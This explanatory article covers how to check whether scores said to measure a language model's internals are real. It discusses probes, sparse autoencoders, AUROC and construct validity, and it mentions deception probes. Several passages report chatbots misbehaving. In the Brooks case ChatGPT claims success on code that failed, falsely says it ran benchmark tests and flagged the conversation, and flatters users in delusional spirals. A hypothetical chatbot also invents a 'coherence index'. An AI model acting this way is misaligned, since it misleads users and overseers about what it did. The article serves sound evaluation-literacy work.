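# Telling real measurements of AI model internals from invented metrics

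## What a measurement of a model's internals is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Along the way, it produces millions of intermediate numbers. A measurement of a model's internals is a score computed from those numbers, or from the fixed numbers that define the network, and used as evidence about the model, for example that it is uncertain or that a statement it is processing is false. Researchers call the study of networks at this level interpretability. Much of its appeal for AI safety is that a model's outputs can hide what is happening inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists deception among the cases that call for looking inside the model.

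Such a score can mislead in two ways. Despite its name, it may not have been computed from the model's internals at all, or it may have been computed from them but not measure the property it is named after.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reported a score of 0.998 for detecting hallucinations (fluent but factually unsupported answers) in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A reader should ask what Aiersilan measured and what the measurement shows.

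The paper answers the first question exactly. The measurement uses the numbers at layer 15 of the network, at the last word-piece of each answer. The second question is harder because Llama did not write the answers. A benchmark called HaluEval supplied a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, along with a passage containing the relevant facts, and Aiersilan ran each question and answer through the model. So the 0.998 shows that the model's internal numbers differ between right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark. The experiment did not test whether the same score would detect hallucinations in answers Llama wrote itself.

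### Weights, activations and output probabilities

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B there are 32 layers, and the list for each token holds 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which mostly moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the running total. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the list h after layer ℓ as

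h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the total after the attention part has added its share. The name for this running total is the residual stream, and most internal scores start from it.

The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP parts. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every text. A text of 100 tokens gives Llama-3.1-8B about 13.5 million residual-stream numbers, counting the initial lists and the output of all 32 layers. Aiersilan's score used 4,096 of these per text. Anyone who reports an internal score has chosen which layers and positions to use.

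After the last layer, the network converts the final list into output probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Most single activations don't have a single meaning. Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations.

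### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The researcher collects texts with known labels (true or false, for example), runs them through the model, saves the activations and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The model itself stays frozen, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, points out. For a linear probe the formula is

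s(h) = w · z(h) + b,

where z(h) is the list of activations after rescaling, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The result is one number per text. Aiersilan fitted probes of this sort on about 280 texts. With 4,096 adjustable weights, a probe can separate 280 texts almost whatever their labels are, so only its performance on texts outside the fitting set counts for anything.

AUROC summarises that performance as the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Aiersilan's test set held about 80 answers, 40 of each kind, which makes about 1,600 positive-negative pairs. An AUROC of 0.998 means the probe put roughly three of those pairs in the wrong order. The figure is an average over three runs at the best-scoring layer.

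A probe can have a high AUROC and still be a poor detector. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents that use software tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe for falsification. With the alarm threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would accept, while these two figures describe thresholds someone might actually use.

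A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a measures how active that direction is on the current input. Training pushes most of the a's to zero, and the directions whose a's are not zero are the active features. A person or another model then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label such as "legal language" or "apology". The label is an interpretation of the feature's computed activity.

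Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is its strength, and observes what the model does. If adding a supposed refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal connection with refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result does not show that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

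### What people compute scores from

Scores with very similar names can come from quite different material.

| Computed from | Example | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations or weights | A probe at layer 15 | The model's files, or access from its developer |
| Output probabilities | Spread of the next-token probabilities | The probabilities, which some services return with the text |
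| Text that the model writes | Agreement among five sampled answers | The text alone |
| The model's statement about itself | "I am 90% confident" | The text alone |
| Nothing identifiable | A named index with no formula, layer or data | Unknown |

Output probabilities are a borderline case. The network does compute them, but they are its final output and concern only the next token. A common score based on them is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "The" (as in "The capital is Paris"), the entropy is high even though there is no doubt about the fact. Entropy is therefore a real measure of uncertainty about the next token, but it may be a poor measure of uncertainty about the answer.

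A model's self-report is text it generated, not a measurement of its internals. When a model writes that its uncertainty is 0.3, nobody has read its activations to get that number.

A score for one model's conduct can come from another model's activations. The *AgentDecept* probe scored the conduct of Google's Gemini using activations recorded while GLM-4.7-Flash processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe may be useful for detecting falsification in transcripts, but it does not measure Gemini's internals.

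A score computed from activations can still be uninformative. Aiersilan compared several kinds of detector on the same material. The EigenScore samples ten continuations of a prompt and measures how widely the final-layer activations at the end of them spread. Self-consistency samples five continuations and measures how far their wording or meaning agrees. On HaluEval with Llama, the EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.529 and the two versions of self-consistency 0.502 and 0.489. The EigenScore, which uses activations, did little better than self-consistency, which uses only text, and all three results are close to chance. Aiersilan attributes this to the set-up, in which both methods sample from the question alone and ignore the answer that the benchmark supplied. A correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question therefore get the same score, apart from sampling noise. Either method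 might do much better on material where the model writes its own answers.

### From a concept to a number

"Hallucination", "uncertainty" and "deception" are constructs, or properties that we can measure only indirectly, through something observable. Social scientists have long dealt with constructs, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI should borrow their method. They describe four levels. The background concept is the loose set of meanings a word has. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including which observable things count. The instrument is the exact procedure that produces numbers, and the measurements are those numbers.

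Wallach and colleagues illustrate the levels with text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". A systematised version names particular groups and particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and defines the score as the total count of these patterns. The instrument might be trained annotators with written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts. Applying the instrument to a set of outputs produces measurements.

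A fault can enter at any link. The definition may leave out something important from the background concept. In the demeaning-text example, a colleague might notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs. Aiersilan defines hallucination as the factual incorrectness of a given answer, which is clear and workable but leaves out part of what concerns a reader who worries about models making things up.

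The measurement procedure may not match the definition. Wallach and colleagues mention a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. The mismatch can be harder to see with a probe, because the fitting procedure will use any difference between the two groups of texts, including unintended ones.

The result of a measurement also depends on the choice of texts. Aiersilan's linear probes for Llama scored 0.998 on HaluEval and 0.914 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers mimic plausible human errors. The best layer was 15 for HaluEval and 13 for TruthfulQA. Each benchmark had a separately fitted probe, so these scores do not show how either probe would do on the other benchmark's questions.

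The last step, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, is to check the numbers against the concept. They also observe that machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Without a definition to compare the procedure with, no one can tell whether the definition or the procedure is at fault. Social scientists who use language models as instruments do this too. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named their concept in a word or short phrase and didn't define it further. One prompt asked the model whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive". For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation of any kind. An invented metric is the extreme case, in which little or nothing connects the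 concept's name to the number.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a score repeats when it should. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes three forms. Internal consistency is agreement among items meant to measure the same construct, test-retest reliability is agreement between occasions, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between equivalent wordings. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high has perfect test-retest reliability, so reliability does not establish what a score means.

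This is a question of validity, and the classic account comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, began with the types of evidence that testers already used. A test has content validity if its items fairly sample the subject it is meant to cover. A deception probe fitted only on false statements about geography would have poor content validity. A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an independent measure of the outcome the tester cares about, taken either at the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). For an internal hallucination score, a natural criterion would be whether the model's answers turn out to be wrong.

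Often there is no criterion that anyone fully trusts, so Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for this situation. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers. These results are convergent evidence, meaning agreement with other measures of the same construct. Suppose too that X hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, although a measure of ambition should correlate with both. This is discriminant evidence, and it rules out the explanation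 that X measures ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl were wary of treating any criterion as the truth. In another of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust that rating over a test. The labels for AI probes deserve the same suspicion, particularly when another model assigned them. But a new instrument can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to justify it. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more regular than touch, a theory of heat explained why, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A probe could in principle become more trustworthy than its labels in the same way, but this would require a comparable body of evidence.

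Later writers use the definition of validity from Messick's *Validity* (1989), a chapter in a standard handbook of educational measurement. NAGB, the board that oversees national school assessments in the United States, quotes it as an "evaluative judgment" of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so the same score can support a modest interpretation but not a bolder one. For example, Aiersilan's 0.998 is good evidence that layer 15 separates HaluEval's correct answers from its hallucinated ones, but much weaker evidence that Llama's activations reveal when Llama is making something up.

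An interpretation can fail in two standard ways. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called them construct underrepresentation, where the test misses part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where the score also varies with something else.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses simple arithmetic to show why AUROC cannot detect whether a score also responds to something other than its target. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it criticises it, and let N be 1 when the review praises the food and 0 when it criticises it. Compare two scores for service, T and T + 0.5N. The second is 1 or 1.5 for every review that praises the service, and 0 or 0.5 for every review that criticises it. Both scores therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC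 of exactly 1, even though the second also changes when only the review's opinion of the food changes.

Klein then looked for the effect in real probes. Klein trained them on reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time, and compared only those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reversing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on the probe. In a second test, on biographies of surgeons and nurses, changing only the person's gender moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the distance between the two occupations. Most of this systematic shift disappeared when the training texts no longer linked the two properties, which suggests that the training data was the main cause. The arithmetic will carry over to other probes,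 but the percentages will not, because Klein studied only linear probes on two mid-sized models, with one named distraction at a time.

### How often benchmark authors check

The largest survey of how researchers handle these questions covers benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

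Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the construct that their benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Evidence for construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, but the reviewers applied a fairly loose standard, counting even articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because when two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

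Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks of behaviour, not measures of internals. The scoring methods they tallied all work on a model's outputs. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer, and others used partial-credit matching, judge models or human ratings. Their figures therefore don't show how often probes or other internal scores lack validation. However, many probes, including Aiersilan's, are trained on labels from benchmarks of this kind, and so on whatever definition of the construct those labels contain.

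## Tracing a score to what was computed

The first check on an internal score is whether someone else could recompute it. Whoever reports the score should be able to state seven things about the calculation. The table lists them for an imaginary probe that scores statements as true or false.

| Item | An adequate entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the exact weights file | Other versions have other weights, and so other activations |
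| Layer | Residual stream after layer 15 | Each layer gives a different list of numbers |
| Token position | Last token of the statement | An average over all tokens gives a different score |
| Inputs | The full texts, with any hidden instructions and formatting | Added text changes the activations |
| Formula | s = w · z(h) + b, with w, b and the rescaling on file | "Based on activations" fits countless formulas |
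| Units and range | No unit, no upper or lower limit, higher means "false" | Without a range, nobody can call 0.87 high or low |
| Code | The script and the versions of its software | Written descriptions leave out steps |

If someone reports only that a score came "from the activations", readers can't tell which layer or token position was used. Llama-3.1-8B produces 3,300 residual-stream vectors for a 100-token text, 33 for each token, and the score could come from any of them or any average of them.

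The next step is to recompute the score by loading the named version of the model, running one of the listed texts through it, taking the activations at the stated layer and position, and applying the formula. The same weights and tokens give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so a probe's score should come out almost identical. Unless the author saved the samples, scores that depend on sampled answers, such as the EigenScore, will differ from run to run, but the published figure should at least fall within the spread of several new runs.

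Reading the code and changing its input can also help, because a script can run without errors and print a number that someone typed into it. If the score stays exactly the same when the text and layer change, the script probably isn't reading activations.

### What each kind of access allows

With open weights, anyone who has suitable hardware can run the model and save every activation. Commercial models usually run on the provider's own machines, and users see only the inputs and outputs (*Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, 2025). OpenAI's developer documentation lists log-probabilities, the logarithms of the output probabilities, among the extra data that a program can request. A value of −0.105 means a probability of about 0.90. But the option doesn't work for every model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes an error message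 stating that reasoning models do not support it.

A chat window returns only text, so a score "of activations" that someone got by chatting with a model was not computed from activations, however technical its description.

A chat can produce a real internal score only if the chatbot can run code. It could then download a small open model and compute a score from that model's activations. Anyone could rerun the code, but the score would describe the downloaded model, not the chatbot.

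Evaluators often describe their access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but papers define "grey-box" differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it includes log-probabilities and the activations of inner neurons. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means logs, prompts and records of tool use, without the model's internals. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* uses it for services that return a probability with the output. An evaluator who reports grey-box access may therefore have had activations, only probabilities, or neither.

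According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current evaluations by outside parties have black-box access. An outside evaluation of a closed model can still include a score computed from the model's internals if the developer supplied the activations or ran the calculation itself, but the evaluator should explain which happened.

### A coherence index of 0.87

In a hypothetical case, a consultant sends a company an assessment of the chatbot its staff use. Another chatbot wrote the assessment, and one line reads, "Internal coherence index: 0.87 (high), from cross-layer activation alignment."

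A formula that fits this description is easy to write. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

It is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The index C could be the average similarity between each layer's output and the output of the layer before it:

C = average over all t and ℓ of cos(hₜ(ℓ−1), hₜ(ℓ)),

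where t is the token position and ℓ is the layer. For 100 tokens and 32 layers, that is an average of 3,200 cosines.

Computing 0.87 from this formula requires the model's weights, the text, the choice of layers and positions, and the resulting 3,300 lists. The consultant's document records none of these. It calls the model "the assistant" and gives no version. The consultant worked in a chat window and never had any activations, so the chatbot wrote 0.87 as text, just as it wrote the word "high" after it.

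The range is also missing. Cosines run from −1 to 1, but an author who prefers a scale from 0 to 1 might report (C + 1)/2. The same activations could then have a "coherence index" of either 0.87 or 0.935.

If the company asks for the formula, the consultant can ask the chatbot, which may well produce the one above. But a formula written afterwards supports the score only if it returns 0.87 from saved activations, and none were saved. Whether an average of cosines is a valid measure of "coherence" can be considered after someone has computed the average.

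Made-up numbers sometimes come with a note saying they aren't real. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, on remarks that reveal such output. One example begins "the data in this table is illustrative" and tells the author to fill in the real numbers. Once an author deletes the remark, a reader can't tell the table from a real one by looking at it.

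### Composite indices and their weights

A composite index combines several scores by weighting and adding them. Its arithmetic can be entirely real and still settle nothing. Take two models with three component scores each, (0.9, 0.4, 0.4) for model X and (0.5, 0.7, 0.7) for model Y. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are

X: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60
Y: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.62

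and Y is ahead. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, X scores 0.65 and Y scores 0.60. Neither model has changed. If the other two weights stay equal to each other, the order switches when the first weight passes 3/7, or about 0.43. A headline that ranks Y above X therefore depends on someone having picked 0.4 and not 0.45.

A component's effect on the total also depends on how much it varies across the models being compared. Suppose an index gives two components a weight of 0.5 each, and one varies from 0 to 1 while the other varies only from 0.50 to 0.52. Despite their equal weights, the first can change the total by up to 0.5 and the second by only 0.01.

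A published benchmark shows how a composite can drift from its name. *PseudoBench* (2026) asked seven AI research agents to carry out projects in support of 200 pseudoscientific claims and write them up as papers. A judge model, GPT-5.4, rated each paper on 14 criteria, which the researchers grouped into report quality (Q), alignment with the claim (A) and persuasiveness (P), each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then defined

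Resistance = 100 − (Q + A + P)/3.

The best agent scored 27.4. The formula is public, so anyone can try it on invented cases. A sloppy paper that fully endorses the claim might have Q = 40, A = 100 and P = 70, while a polished paper that weakens the claim might have Q = 100, A = 40 and P = 70. Both get a Resistance of 30, but most people would call only the second one resistance. The researchers caution that a higher score means lower overall hazard and does not directly measure refusal. They report refusal rates separately, and the rate of outright refusal was close to zero.

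Any set of weights, including equal weights, needs a justification. One good justification is prediction. If an index is supposed to warn of wrong answers, a researcher can record its components for several hundred answers, fit the weights that best predict which ones are wrong, and test those weights on new answers. Whether an answer is wrong is then the index's criterion in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. Costs can also justify weights. A company that estimates that one kind of failure costs twice as much as another has a reason to weight them two to one, and someone who disagrees with the estimate can substitute their own.

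Without a reason of this kind, it is better to report the components separately. X scores higher on the first and Y on the other two, and the total adds only the author's choice of weights. If one component has no source, like the consultant's 0.87, part of the total was never measured, and adding other scores to it doesn't fix that.

### Theories built with a chatbot

The best-known case of a chatbot inventing results is about cryptography, not AI internals, but it shows how a chatbot can go from doing real calculations to making up results. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who had not finished high school, spent 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a theory in which numbers change over time, which ChatGPT named Chronoarithmics. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports from the transcript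 that ChatGPT began by writing real programs to break encryption and, when these made little headway, reported success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao, who assessed the formulas and programs for the reporters, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". He also noticed that the theory mixed precise mathematical terms with informal uses of the same words.

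Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, adds that Brooks himself ran some of the code on his laptop for hours, with no idea what it was doing. ChatGPT also falsely told him that they had tested their discoveries against real benchmarks. By mid-May, Brooks was writing to cryptographers that his system had broken standard encryption methods. One expert replied. DT Next describes a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof, while Milton describes a cryptography expert who sent puzzles to solve with the theory. Either way, the expert sensibly asked for the calculation rather than more explanation.

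According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. A chatbot's statement that it has measured its own activations deserves no more trust than those claims, because it too may describe a process that never ran.

Other users have had experiences like Brooks's. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in about 37.5% of their messages. This figure is approximate because a language model labelled the messages,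 and it agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time on a sample. The participants were volunteers who had already reported harm, so the study can't show how common such theories are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in a category that covers false beliefs of every kind.

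Asking the same chatbot for reassurance, as Brooks did more than 50 times, is a weak check. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025), offers better checks. It first lists warning signs, including a long conversation, new terminology and words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". These are reasons to check a theory but don't show that it is false. The first check is to give the work to a different leading model, in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, without revealing whose work it is. The user should decide how much weight to give the verdict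 before reading it.

Asking another model is quick, but the results are mixed. Google's Gemini helped Brooks out of his delusion when he described the theory neutrally and asked for the odds that it was wrong. But Milton reports that about a week earlier, when Brooks's questions were more leading, Gemini had compared him to Einstein. Another reader tried eggsyntax's prompt on what they called a crank-flavoured essay about ageing. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay lavishly, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty. These models were judging a piece of writing, so they could have spotted a contradiction in the consultant's document but could not have recovered activations that nobody saved.

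In the post's second, more laborious check, the person proposing a theory states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could refute it, publicly registers the prediction and then runs the experiment. A commenter objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment of this kind. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that mentioning exceptions would give people who had been fooled an easy excuse. The objection is weaker for a score that is supposed to measure a model's internals, because someone who understands the score should be able to predict something about its value on new texts, even if only which of two texts will score higher.

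### When AI help is no objection

A chatbot's help in producing a score is not a reason to reject it. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that an AI model took under 30 minutes to do calculations that had taken the physicist Alex Lupsasca considerable time and effort. Lupsasca had already done the work, so he was in a good position to judge the result. He later joined OpenAI's science programme. In an addendum to the post, eggsyntax argues more generally that ideas should be judged by their content, not by how someone generated them.

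arXiv's rule draws the line in a similar place. The Next Web notes that researchers may still use language models for drafting, editing and analysis. The penalty is for authors who paste in output without checking it. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the server requires "incontrovertible evidence" before it suspends anyone, so a paper that escapes suspension has not thereby shown that its numbers are real.

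The way to test an internal score is to check its computation. A script that loads a named open model and returns the published score on anyone's machine gives the score a source, even if a chatbot wrote the script. Other people can't trace a score that a professor worked out by hand and reported without the model version, layer or formula.

A professional appearance doesn't help tell these cases apart. Data & Society recounts how the son of Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. A few prompts later he had a complete paper with figures and references. The agents in *PseudoBench* took 3.5 to 14 minutes on average to produce a paper, and each averaged over 80 out of 100 for report quality.

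The benchmark also offers weak evidence that calculation makes false claims harder to support. The agents' papers preserved mathematical claims less faithfully than claims about physics, engineering or the earth, scoring around 74 against around 86. The researchers suggest that mathematical claims may have scored lower because a calculation can check them directly. That is at best a partial explanation, because claims about souls and mystic energy also scored around 74, and no calculation could have checked those.

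## How labels, metaphors and borrowed diagnoses enter evaluation

A score can be computed correctly and still have a name that overstates what it measures. This tends to happen in stages. Someone computes a quantity, such as the sum of a model's answers to a questionnaire, and names it after a human or physical property, perhaps only for convenience. They or a later user add cut-offs, so that any total above a certain line is labelled "high anxiety". Other people then cite the name as if it were the finding. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest and the first paper contains a warning against reading the name literally.

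### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the programs would do. He called names such as UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remark that a researcher who uses such a name is "merely begging the question". McDermott proposed calling the same piece of code G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in a summary of McDermott's paper, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

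Mitchell extends the criticism to benchmarks. One widely used test was called General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when a Microsoft system scored above the human level on it, a headline said the company's AI had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. The test covered only a limited version of that ability, and models could do well on many such benchmarks by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Language models have since improved enormously, but a high score on that test was weak evidence of general understanding at the time.

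Mitchell argues that these names mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems, even if researchers mean them only as shorthand. The labels on sparse autoencoder features carry the same risk. Calling a feature "the deception feature" instead of "Feature 20,317" encourages a reader to assume that someone has tested its connection with deception.

### Jingle and jangle

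A reader who compares studies can also wrongly assume that two things are the same because they share a name (the jingle fallacy) or that they differ because their names do (the jangle fallacy).

"Hallucination" invites the jingle fallacy. Aiersilan counted an answer as a hallucination if it was factually wrong. A researcher who checks summaries might count any statement that the source document doesn't support. A summary of a news story that correctly adds that Paris is the capital of France would contain a hallucination only under the second rule. Two models with "hallucination rates" of 5% under different rules may therefore behave differently. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists hallucination among the terms with competing definitions and argues that readers need to know which one a researcher used. It also notes that the word normally implies an ability to perceive, which neither rule tests.

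*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) found conditions that favour the same mistake in 17 influential papers that proposed computed measures of social concepts. All 17 defined their concept at least partly, but only one fully checked its measure against an independent instrument. Two papers that both report "bias" could therefore be measuring different mixtures of bias and other things. *The Proxy Presumption* calls this a jangle fallacy, although by the usual definitions it is a jingle fallacy.

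The terms "hallucination" and "confabulation" could create a jangle. Psychologists use "confabulation" for a phenomenon similar to AI hallucination, and *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) suggests it might help explain hallucination. Suppose one team reports a model's hallucination rate and another reports its confabulation rate, but both calculated the share of wrong answers to the same questions. A reader who treats the two results as separate evidence counts one measurement twice. The average cosine in the consultant's example could likewise appear as "coherence", "stability" and "integration" in three reports, or in three components of one index.

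### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

Psychiatric language is an instructive case because clinical questionnaires come with cut-offs for people. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory that asks how someone feels at the moment. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"). The score is the sum, from 20 to 80. Clinicians commonly read 20–37 as no or low anxiety in people, 38–44 as moderate and 45–80 as high.

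The researchers sent each item to GPT-4 as a separate request. In one condition, every item followed a first-person story of about 300 words describing a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush. In another, they added a relaxation exercise of similar length between the story and the item.

| Text before each item | GPT-4's average total | Band for people |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
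| Trauma story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| Trauma story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Between moderate and high |

The bands make small differences look important. The paper prints 25 individual scores for the last condition, and these average 45.3, not 44.4, because the entries for one exercise don't match their printed average. A difference of 0.9 on a 60-point scale hardly matters, but it would change the label to "high anxiety".

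The data support a large effect on GPT-4's answers. The choice of story also mattered, with totals averaging 61.6 after the accident story and 77.2 after the base version of the military story. But the researchers didn't have GPT-4's activations, so the score doesn't measure the model's internals, regardless of what the score is called.

Ben-Zion and colleagues write that the term anxiety is "used metaphorically" and that language models cannot experience emotions in a human way. But in the discussion, they write that emotional text negatively affects GPT-4 and causes fluctuations in "its anxiety state". The university's press release, UZH News' *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, opens with the claim that traumatic stories can cause stress and anxiety in AI language models as well as in people, and adds that the models respond to therapy.

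The paper also took its label from earlier work, which gave evidence that "anxiety-inducing prompts" worsen a model's biases. The researchers hypothesised that relaxation texts could reduce those biases, but they measured only the questionnaire total and left the effect on other tasks to future work. To conclude from a lower total that the model would behave more fairly, a reader has to assume that both reflect one underlying anxiety. The label suggests this, but the experiment didn't test it.

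### Anxiety or a likely continuation

GPT-4's training text includes questionnaires and accounts of how people feel after trauma, so it might give anxious answers simply because such answers usually follow such stories. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, tested this explanation by showing the texts to other language models and asking what a person who had read them would score. If those models can predict the experiment's result from the texts, the result can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text.

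They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all from developers other than OpenAI, as forecasting models. None of the models' outputs reported familiarity with the study. All three models predicted the direction and size of both the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation texts, but they didn't reproduce the scores for individual stories and exercises.

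A successful forecast shows that this experiment could not determine whether GPT-4 has anything like anxiety, because a model that shared the human process would give the same answers. Two results did not match the forecasts. GPT-4's score fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual that Ben-Zion and colleagues had used as a neutral text, but the fall did not reappear when Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment on several models. In those reruns, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber don't count either result as evidence of a state, though they regard Claude's larger fall as a good place to start looking inside that model.

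A second study of induced emotions has a similar weakness. Wekenborg and colleagues used written scenarios to induce states such as sadness in several models, and found that a mindfulness text lowered the models' ratings of those states. According to Schulz and Scheuber, the same text also lowered the ratings by more than half when no state had been induced. Lower ratings are therefore poor evidence that the text relieved any induced state.

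### Chatbots as therapy clients

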